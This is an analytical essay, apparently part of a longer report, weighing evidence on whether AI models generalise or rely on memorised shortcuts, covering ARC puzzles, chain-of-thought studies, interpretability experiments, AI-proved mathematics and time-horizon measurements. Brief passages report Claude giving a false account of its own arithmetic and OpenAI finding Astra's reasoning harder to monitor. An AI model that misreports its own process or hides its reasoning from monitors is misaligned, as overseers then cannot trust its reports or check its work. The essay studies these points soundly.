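The comparison with people is less certain than it looks in the table. Beger and colleagues couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. It's much more likely that many were sensible rules that people described badly, but the true gap could still be well below 20 points. The people also saw coloured images while the models read numbers, and nobody has tested whether people who read numbers would use the same shortcuts.

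*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) presents 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. More test grids make it harder to succeed with a rule that works only by coincidence. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

If a model either found the right rule and always applied it correctly or failed every grid, it would solve 63% of whole puzzles too. If it had an independent 63% chance on each grid, it would solve all ten only 1% of the time. The actual result lies between these extremes. Some failures probably came from rules that fit only some of the grids, and others from mistakes in applying a correct rule. Mondorf and colleagues used only models with public weights so that others could repeat the work, and their results don't show how a system like Astra would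 do.

### Apple's puzzle study

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of gradually increasing size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves for n discs, so five discs take 31 moves and ten take 1,023. Beyond a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to zero, even when the researchers gave them the algorithm.

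Alex Lawsen replied that the largest puzzles required more text than the models could produce. He also showed that some of the river-crossing puzzles the models failed had no solution. When he asked models to write a program to print the moves, they could solve a Tower of Hanoi much larger than the ones they had supposedly failed.

Occasional mistakes can also look like a collapse on longer puzzles. A solver that gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99.9% of the time will complete five discs 97% of the time, ten discs 36% of the time, and twelve discs, which take 4,095 moves, only 2% of the time. A person writing out thousands of moves by hand would also make mistakes, and we wouldn't conclude that they didn't know the method.

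But another of Apple's results holds up despite these replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did almost perfectly on the 31 moves of the five-disc tower, yet failed a solvable river crossing that takes only 11 moves. The tower is a standard textbook exercise, while larger river crossings are rare online, so the pattern resembles GPT-4's results with ciphers. It's weaker evidence than the cipher results, though, because finding a legal crossing takes more search than following the tower's simple rule.

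In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI calls Apple's results wrong. He attributes them to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati thinks training gives a model a limited reach, which newer models have only extended. Measuring errors per move on larger puzzles could distinguish these views. The error rate should stay about the same as the puzzles grow if a model has learned the algorithm, but jump if it has reached the limit of its training.

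### Does written reasoning describe the real computation?

Reasoning models write a long text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Mitchell, quoted in Quanta Magazine, cautions against reading this text as a record of how the model reached its answer, because it improves results but doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model, and because much of it can be removed.

Several experiments support her. Kambhampati's group replaced correct chains of thought with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and performance on a formal reasoning task didn't suffer. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could sometimes substitute for readable reasoning. In another study, between 30% and 60% of the reasoning steps in open models had very little effect on their answers to maths questions. Most of this work used smaller models, and the researchers accept that the results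 may not hold for the best commercial ones.

Readers may also give too much weight to dramatic moments, such as when a model writes that it has spotted a mistake and changes its plan. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o changed plans in a minority of attempts, and that those attempts were usually less accurate than the rest. Changing plans may still help, since a model may do it mostly on problems that are already going badly.

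But written steps can be useful whether or not they describe everything the model computes. GPT-4o, for example, did far better on ciphers when it wrote out the letters. To test whether a particular step matters, researchers can change it and see whether the answer changes too. If they alter the letter table in a cipher solution and the model's answer follows the altered table, the model was using the table.

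Outsiders can rarely do this with the leading models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw reasoning. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. Bubeck said that anyone could look at its chain of thought, but according to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI had released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. If leading models do more of their work in forms that people can't read, written reasoning will become weaker evidence for both skeptics and scaling advocates.

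### What the ARC replays show

Because ARC-AGI-3 records every move, reviewers can compare what a model wrote with what it did next. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation reviewed 160 replays from two models that had both scored under 0.5%. AI coding tools compared the models' reasoning with a written solution for each game, and a person checked the findings. ARC Prize found three common problems:

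- The models noticed what an action did but didn't turn it into a plan. In one game, Opus learned within six moves that one key rotated a bucket and another dipped it in paint. It never worked out that it should turn the bucket the right way before dipping it.
- They mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player hits a ball at a wall of bricks.
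- They won a level without understanding it. Opus completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The next level required it to match shapes and push them, but it kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

We would expect these mistaken identities from a system that relies on stored templates. The 37-action win is a good example of how evidence about process can be more informative than a score. Someone who knew only that Opus had passed the first level would give it a fair chance at the second, while someone who had read its theory about clicking would expect it to struggle. But ARC Prize already knew the result when it interpreted the replay. To test properly whether replays are useful, reviewers could read only the first level's replay and predict what would happen in the second.

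The two models also failed differently. Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory too soon, while GPT-5.5 would mention the right idea and then not act on it. Their scores alone wouldn't have shown this. But GPT-5.5 hadn't returned its reasoning in the official test, so ARC Prize took the reasoning from a separate set-up that asked for more explanation. The model may have played differently there.

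In Astra's replays, by contrast, ARC Prize found that the model had invented a compact notation for each game. The note "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" is an ordered plan for two coloured mechanisms, and other notes recorded where each control was or which way the player was facing. When Astra could write code, it wrote a route finder for a maze game, then added programs for combat and for moving guards. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened in the game. Opus had no such check when it carried its theory about clicking into the second level.

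The notes and programs are evidence in Astra's favour because they show it combining known parts into a new procedure, which is what Chollet called reasoning in the strong sense. A skeptic could object that route finders are familiar programs, but Chollet's description doesn't require the parts to be new.

The strength of that evidence depends on the set-up. ARC Prize chose which examples to publish, and Astra's near-perfect run relied on a hidden reasoning state that ARC Prize can't read, so we know least about the process behind the best result. In the Standard harness, where Astra relies on its notes, testers would learn more by editing a note than by just reading the notes. They could change a button's recorded position and see whether Astra clicks in the wrong place or notices the conflict with the screen and corrects the note.

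### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can examine the numbers it computes. Mondorf and colleagues did this with their puzzles and found that the models' internal representations grouped puzzles by the operation they required, such as recolouring, removing or moving an object, even when the puzzles had quite different rules and layouts. This is evidence against the idea that a model treats every puzzle as a separate memorised case. The groups matched the designers' broader concepts, such as inside and outside, much less closely. The grouping shows that information about the operation is present in the model, but not whether the model uses it to get its answer.

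To show how a model reaches an answer, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether the answer changes. In 2025, Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The model had evidently used the state as an intermediate step rather than just recalling a stored link between Dallas and Austin.

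Studies of arithmetic have found both general algorithms and collections of rules of thumb:

- In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small network that added numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They had trained it on 30% of the possible pairs, and it eventually got the rest right too. It had learned to represent numbers as rotations and to add them with trigonometry. When the researchers removed the parts that did this, it could no longer add.
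- A 2024 study of Llama 3 8B and other language models described their arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". Individual units responded to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range, and many of them together picked out the answer. Switching off the units for a pattern mainly harmed the sums that fitted it.
- Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One estimated the rough size of the answer while the other worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to do.

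Claude gave a correct answer but a false account of how it got there. If a model relies on a bag of heuristics, its accuracy should fall where few of them apply, such as with much longer numbers. That is a more specific prediction for a skeptic to test than "it only memorises". The small network shows that training can also produce a fully general method for a narrow task.

Researchers have asked similar questions about world models, which are internal representations of how a situation works. A network that had learned Othello only from lists of moves represented the state of the board. When researchers changed that representation, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using the representation to make its predictions.

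In a 2024 study, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi routes in New York. The models almost always suggested legal turns, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from one model's answers contained streets that don't exist. When they closed 1% of the streets, accuracy dropped from nearly 100% to 67%. Models trained on random routes, which cover more unusual situations, formed better maps. An ordinary test of legal turns would have missed the weakness, but adding a few detours revealed it without anyone examining the model's internals.

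Interventions give the most direct evidence of how a model reaches its answers, but they explain only a small part of what it does. Anthropic said that its method captured only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. A finding about how a model does one sum doesn't show how it plans a research project. Outsiders also can't run such experiments on Astra because OpenAI hasn't released its weights.

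### Shortcuts that people use, and methods that they don't

Defenders of AI often point out that people use shortcuts too. Beger and colleagues' figures support this, since people gave an unintended or wrong rule for at least 7% of their correct answers. Nobody denies that those people have general intelligence, so a few shortcuts can't prove that a model lacks it. It matters more how often a solver uses shortcuts and how it responds when one fails. A person who has confused two games usually realises it after a few surprising moves, whereas Opus kept its theory for the rest of the run.

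A better objection is that a strange process may generalise just as well as a human one. People don't add with trigonometry, but the small network did, and it got the right answers on pairs it had never seen. Mitchell gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which relies on complicated statistical associations that nobody fully understands but that seem to work. A skeptic who rejects a method only because it isn't human is no longer making a claim about generalisation.

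Bubeck thinks it's more productive to discuss what models can do than how they do it. That's reasonable if someone can check each answer, as with a formal proof. If a proof is valid, it doesn't matter whether the model found it by insight or by recalling something similar. But a forecast about AGI covers many tasks that nobody has tried and that are often hard to check. For those tasks, Mitchell has grounds to want models to get the right answer for the right reason.

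Skeptics who object to how a system reaches its answers should say where they expect its method to fail. If its rule depends on the numbers that stand for colours, they can predict that it will fail when someone changes those numbers. If it plans routes from a false map, they can predict that it will fail when it has to take a detour. If the system passes these tests, its method may still be unlike ours, but the skeptics no longer have a reason to expect it to generalise worse.

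## What do research, jobs and lasting learning show that puzzles cannot?

A skeptic who expects a model's methods to fail on unfamiliar tasks can look for those failures in ordinary work. An ARC game has a definite goal and responds immediately to every move, but a researcher has to decide which question is worth asking, may wait months to learn whether an idea was good, and may have to start again when a rival publishes first.

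Open-ended work is a broader test than a puzzle, but the results are harder to interpret. When an AI system succeeds at a job, people have often chosen the task, supplied the background and thrown away the bad attempts. It may also fail only because nobody gave it the right files. A lot of work is routine, so a system can do it well without adapting.

### Which economic results could count against Chollet?

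Chollet said in 2024 that memorisation could automate almost anything as long as the setting doesn't change. He told Patel that the space of possible tasks is infinite, so a model trained on millions of them has seen practically none of it. On this view, rising revenue at AI companies or the automation of a million call-centre jobs would not be evidence against his position.

He also forecast that there would be more software engineers in five years, by June 2029. Anyone will be able to check this, but it is only loosely connected to his theory, because the number of engineers depends on how much software people want as well as how much work each program takes. If AI halves the work per program and cheaper software raises demand to 2.5 times its previous level, employment rises by 25% (0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25). His forecast would then come true even though AI had taken over half the work on each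 program. A recession could make the forecast fail without any change in what AI can do.

The labour-market evidence is similarly ambiguous. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Even if AI caused this gap, Chollet can reply that junior work tends to be the most routine. According to a September article from MIT Sloan, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Deciding what to build may now be the main constraint, though new software may also take time to find users.

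A better test is how an AI system copes when a job changes. Suppose an insurer's AI system and its human staff both handle 95% of claims correctly, and the government then rewrites the rules. The staff drop to 85% and recover within a week by reading the new rules and asking questions. If the AI system recovers just as fast by reading the same documents, it has adapted, at least to a modest change. If it stays at 70% until its developer retrains it on thousands of new claims, Chollet's explanation looks right. Firms could make this comparison whenever a law, product or supplier changes. If AI systems kept up across many occupations, including after changes with no close precedent, memorisation would be a poor explanation.

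### Open mathematical problems

Mathematics is somewhere between puzzles and open-ended work. The goal is exact, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. But nobody knows the answer to an open problem, so a model can't have memorised it.

Many open problems remain unsolved only because few people have tried them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark that avoids such problems. It uses problems posed or studied by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, picked 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he chose only problems whose solution, if found by a person, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality.

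Each model got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access, but it could consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

Epoch then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which don't count towards the benchmark score. Across all attempts, it solved five problems:

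| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The costs in the table exclude failed attempts. In total, the attempts cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved problem. Astra solved two problems every time but failed in all 172 attempts at others, so its success depended much more on the problem than on luck.

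The 3% score also covers two tasks, finding a proof and writing it in Lean, and the second can be enormous. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance problem in May, the written proof took 18 pages, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the Lean library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A month after Epoch announced its benchmark, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. By 29 October, someone had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 problems, and Epoch says OpenAI's release solved many of them at once. A skeptic who took Astra's 3% as a sign of a lasting limit would have had to reconsider within weeks.

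Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. If each family roughly corresponds to one problem, the model produced a publishable result on about 9% of them. Ernest Davis had asked for this kind of denominator when OpenAI announced Astra's ten conjectures. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. But OpenAI hasn't published the problems the model failed to solve, though MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants it to, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). With that list, mathematicians could look for a pattern, such as whether the model fails whenever no existing technique comes close to solving the problem.

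Checking the manuscripts will take a long time. In late November, about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant, only one of which had been checked in Lean. Sutherland expects most of the release to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

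A Lean proof removes most doubts about the logic, but people still have to check that the code states the right theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen's team at the University of Cambridge studied OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem and found that the Lean code doesn't match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

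Even if a large minority of the unchecked proofs fail, there would still be too many correct ones to explain as retrieval of known answers. A skeptic would find it harder to judge how much of each method people had already worked out.

In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the equations behind three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a consistent mathematical object. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that Balaban's programme was very complicated but had no obvious obstacles, and that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. A committee of physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the proof after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity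 Stunt*, the Columbia University mathematician Peter Woit objects that the official statement of the prize problem excludes this weak kind of existence proof.

The second half of that problem, the mass gap, is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten sees no work comparable to Balaban's to build on and guesses that a solution is pretty far off. A skeptic who thinks models mainly finish what people have started can therefore make the risky prediction that AI will keep solving problems like the first half but make little progress on the second.

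Some results already challenge that view. Quanta Magazine calls the unit distance solution innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant area, although human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about which formulas computers can evaluate efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) says Anthropic's proof passed three separate proof checkers, though no full review by mathematicians is on record. The article also says many recent results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, and suggests AI is now building general tools. If experts confirm that the framework is new and came from the models, it will be much stronger evidence of adaptation than any number of separate solutions.

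Mathematicians also disagree about what the proofs are worth to people. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for the October results, but he is sure that mathematicians who understood the ideas could do many new things with them. Even a proof that nobody understands is evidence that a system can solve hard problems. There is much less evidence that a system can explain a result or see what it leads to, which are also parts of a mathematician's job.

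### Research without an answer key

In most sciences, no program can certify that a result is correct, let alone interesting. Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as Opus on one of the papers.

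This supports the skeptics' view that writing and running code is easier for models than judging what would answer a question. But two cases are too few to establish how often agents fail, and the models are older than Astra. Authors may also prefer their own approach to a problem. A larger study could mix the agents' papers with papers by graduate students who worked on the same questions, and ask reviewers to judge them without knowing who wrote each one.

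The choice of question matters too. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some questions in its release, because the questions were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. According to Infobae, they suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model did some of the open-ended part of the work, and OpenAI could strengthen its case by showing how the model chose the problems.

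### Where did the new idea come from?

On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. (Enzymes are molecules, mostly proteins, that speed up chemical reactions.) A group in Copenhagen then told the New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts can be true, since Claude may have contributed a useful step to work that was mostly the group's. To decide how much credit Claude deserves, someone has to split the discovery into steps and find out where each first appeared.

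To determine who originated the key hypothesis, investigators should start with dated records. The group's laboratory notes and drafts show what it already knew, and the full conversation shows what it told Claude and how Claude replied. If the group had written down the hypothesis before Claude mentioned it, Claude didn't originate it. If Claude mentioned it first, investigators should search the literature for it, including papers that describe it in different terms.

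This search can reverse the verdict. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports Bloom's reply that his website lists a problem as open when he personally doesn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed. Finding those papers was useful, but a skeptic would have expected a model with a large store of text to be good at it. The August dispute about Astra was less clear-cut. According to Scientific American, experts said that two of its most exciting results were new but used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

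Records can't settle everything, because a model might have picked up an idea in training. Mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. Outsiders can't resolve a dispute like this without the company's logs and training data.

When the group shared its findings with Claude in a conversation, an experiment can help show how much they contributed to the idea. Investigators could take a version of Claude whose training ended before that conversation and ask it the decisive question 20 times with those findings in the prompt and 20 times with only published papers. If it reaches the key hypothesis 15 times with the findings and once without them, the findings supplied most of the idea. If it reaches the hypothesis 15 times with them and 14 times without, Claude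 could have reached it without the group's help. Investigators would have to keep hints from hindsight out of the question, since knowing which question to ask may have been the hardest part.

### Time horizons and reliability

The research organisation METR measures how long a task an AI system can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the success rates. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is:

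P(t) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ H)^β]

H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A system with a five-hour horizon may take much less than five hours to finish a task of that length.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which success is four times as likely as failure. It equals H ÷ 4^(1/β), so when β is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR's early estimates for two models show how large the gap between the two horizons can be. The last column shows what the 80% horizon would be if the model's chance of a fatal mistake were the same in every minute of a task.

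| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon with a constant error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |

For the older model, assuming a constant error rate gives a value close to the measured one. For Opus 4.5 it gives a value that is far too high, which suggests that the model failed at some fairly short tasks while succeeding at some much longer ones. Its success evidently depended on the kind of task as well as the length. A skeptic would expect this from a system that is more familiar with some kinds of work than others, but people have uneven skills too. The estimate is also rough, because METR had few long tasks. Its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to over 20 hours.

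An 80% success rate is still low for most jobs. If a project has ten such tasks in a row and nobody corrects the mistakes, the chance of completing them all is 0.8^10, or 11%. Even a 50% success rate may be enough when answers are easy to check. Four independent attempts would give a 94% chance of at least one success, which a proof checker can pick out. But attempts are rarely independent. In Epoch's results, Astra solved some problems every time and failed at others however often it tried. Open-ended work may also have no easy check, in which case a manager can't just run the system four times and keep the right answer.

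In May 2026, METR warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, a limit Claude Mythos Preview had already reached. The tasks also have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, and METR found that models did worse on messier ones. A long time horizon is therefore good evidence that a system can carry out a well-specified project. Scaling advocates would have a stronger case if they showed an equally long horizon, at a success rate of 80% or better, on projects where the client changes the goal halfway through.

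### Does learning last?

An employee who makes a mistake in March should know better in June. Continual learning means keeping what one has learned and building on it. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017), Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed a measure of the first part. A system learns T tasks in order, and R(j, i) is its score on task i just after it has learned task j. Backward transfer is the average change in its scores on the earlier tasks by the end:

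Backward transfer = average over i < T of [R(T, i) − R(i, i)]

Suppose an AI assistant learns three office procedures and scores 80% on each of the first two right after learning them. After learning the third, it scores 60% on the first and 70% on the second. Its backward transfer is (−20 − 10) ÷ 2, or −15 points, so it has forgotten part of what it knew. To measure whether earlier learning helps with new procedures, a tester can compare the assistant's score on the third procedure with that of a fresh copy that hasn't learned the first two. If the assistant scores 80% and the fresh copy scores 65%, the earlier learning added 15 points.

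Developers can make learning last by saving notes for the model to read later or by changing its weights. Notes are simple, but Astra's lower ARC score when it had to rely on them shows how much they can leave out. Changing the weights through training can preserve facts but make them harder to reason from. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen et al., Google DeepMind and Stanford, 2025) found that models often drew conclusions more flexibly from new facts in the prompt than from the same facts learned in training. For example, a model trained on a statement that one thing is bigger than another may not be able to say which is smaller.

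GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage is the clearest published measurement of lasting learning in a leading model, and Forrester saw Astra learn only within a session. For a better measurement, testers could give Astra 50 related jobs over a month with its normal memory features switched on. They could then compare its results on the last ten jobs with those of a copy whose memory they had wiped. Skeptics who think lasting learning is what's missing should say beforehand how large an improvement would surprise them.

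### Twenty hours or twenty million miles

People also seem to need much less data than machines. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on limited text, estimate that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as much. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because Llama 3 learned far more facts than a 13-year-old knows, and a child also learns from seeing, touching and talking. Better design can also narrow the gap. In the 2023 competition, models with a better design outperformed some that had trained on trillions of words, at least on the challenge's own tests.

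LeCun's teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, or 500 miles at an average of 25 miles an hour. By January 2020, months before it opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Waymo had driven 20 million miles on public roads, 40,000 times as far, and billions more in simulation. Many of those miles were for testing the cars rather than training them, and a teenager with 20 hours of practice is still a fairly dangerous driver. Kusano and colleagues (2025) at Waymo later reported that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than a human benchmark. In Chollet's terms, this is great skill that took a huge amount of experience, so it is weak evidence of intelligence.

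The usual objection is that the teenager didn't start from nothing. Patel argued in 2024 that our ancestors had billions of years of evolution to learn how objects and spaces work. A teenager has also spent 16 years looking at the world and moving around in it. Chollet's formula counts both priors and experience, so the teenager may not be the more efficient learner.

But the genome limits how much evolution could have passed on. It has about three billion letters, each carrying up to two bits, so it holds at most 750 megabytes. The weights of a large language model take up hundreds of times as much space. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that much animal behaviour is innate and that the genome encodes it as compact rules for wiring the brain. Evolution could therefore have given us good eyesight, a sense of how things move and an efficient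 way to learn, but no stored record of driving, because none of our distant ancestors drove.

The objection is a good reason to let machines have long general training before the comparison starts, but it doesn't explain why a machine would then need millions more examples for each new skill. A fairer test would start with a person and a robot that can both already see, steer and follow instructions. It would give them a vehicle that neither has operated, such as a forklift, and count the hours until each can use it safely.

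## What would count against the view that scaling leads to AGI?

If a robot needs a thousand hours to learn to drive a forklift, a scaling advocate can always reply that a larger model would need fewer. That reply can be tested only if the advocate also says how many fewer, and what they would conclude if the larger model needed just as many. Few advocates have specified this, so the table reconstructs what each version of the scaling view rules out.

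| Version | What would count against it | What wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: predicting text is enough | Failures on novel tasks that don't shrink as pretrained models grow | Failures that shrink slowly |
| Broad: reinforcement learning, test-time computation and tools as well | A lasting plateau on novel tasks despite much larger training runs, or gains only where software can check the answers | A plateau while companies hold back |
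| Indirect: scaled systems will find the missing ideas | AI does most of the work in AI research, but advances come no faster and people still supply the important ideas | Failure at puzzles or ordinary jobs |

### Failures that larger models keep

In 2023, Patel's Skeptic complained that a model could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, could not name her son. Berglund and colleagues tested this weakness in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) by training versions of GPT-3 on invented facts and then asking about them in the opposite direction. None could answer reliably, although the largest had 500 times as many parameters as the smallest.

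A few blind spots like this wouldn't refute the narrow version, but a general failure at novel tasks would. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was probably OpenAI's largest pretrained model at the time. On ARC Prize's leaderboard, it solved only about 10% of ARC-AGI-1, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. Two months earlier, o3 had scored 75.7% using reinforcement learning and long reasoning. GPT-4.5's low score counts against the narrow version because Chollet designed the test to measure adaptation.

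Testers need a score that measures partial progress to tell whether a failure is shrinking. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that some abilities that seem to appear suddenly look gradual when researchers measure the probability of the right answer instead of counting complete successes. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a larger model raises the chance of getting each step right from 30% to 50%. Its chance of completing the task is still 0.1%, so a tester with 100 such tasks would probably record zero successes for both models. A model with a 90% chance per step would complete about 35 of them.

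A shortage of text could also stop progress. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that models will exhaust the stock of good public text between 2026 and 2032. Forecasts of AGI from larger text models depend on there being enough text, so a plateau caused by missing data would prove them wrong, even though Patel's Believer thought it odd to dismiss an approach that would have worked if the internet were bigger.

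### Gains where software can check the answers

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares trends on four measures. Progress sped up on three of them (Epoch's general index, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index) around the time reasoning models arrived in late 2024. These measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and therefore use reinforcement learning most easily.

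The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to write working code without outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies haven't trained models for these conditions. If so, the result would support a skeptic who thinks models improve at what companies train them to do. But software scores WeirdML too, so it can't show what happens on tasks that are hard to check. Epoch also had only about a year of earlier results for comparison.

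The contrast was sharper by November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in number theory, and that Anthropic had then cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. He also calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. That is one reader's opinion, but editors could test it every six months by comparing essays by the newest model and its predecessor without knowing which was which. If they still preferred the newer one only half the time after two years, while the mathematics kept improving, the broad version would be in doubt.

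Learning from experience is another weakness that might persist. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether a model gets better at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly, and reported that AI seemed to struggle. Astra came out two months later, so this result may already be out of date. An advocate of scaling could make the benchmark a useful test by predicting what the next generation of models will score.

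### How long would a slowdown have to last?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a convenient measure of the overall trend. Epoch AI calculates it from at least four benchmark scores per model, drawn from over three dozen benchmarks. Globaia, which charts the index, explains that Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch recalculates the index when it adds models or benchmarks, which can shift old scores by a few points.

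According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In another Epoch AI analysis, the rate rose in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15. An end to progress would therefore have to appear as a clear drop from about 14 or 15 points a year.

A year of flat top scores isn't enough to count against the view. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 almost a year later. Anyone who declared the end of scaling then would have looked wrong by December 2024, when o1 scored 142.7. Shorter gaps are even weaker evidence. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, and none of the models that Epoch lists up to the beginning of August beat it. But at 14 points a year, the top score should rise only about two points in eight weeks, which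 is less than the margin of error on a leading model's score, about three points either way.

We can estimate how long a slowdown would have to last to count against the view. Suppose, for illustration, that an advocate expects gains of 14 points a year and a skeptic expects 5, and that measurement error and the timing of releases give a standard deviation of 4 points around either forecast.

- A rise of 3 points in six months favours the skeptic by a factor of only 1.6.
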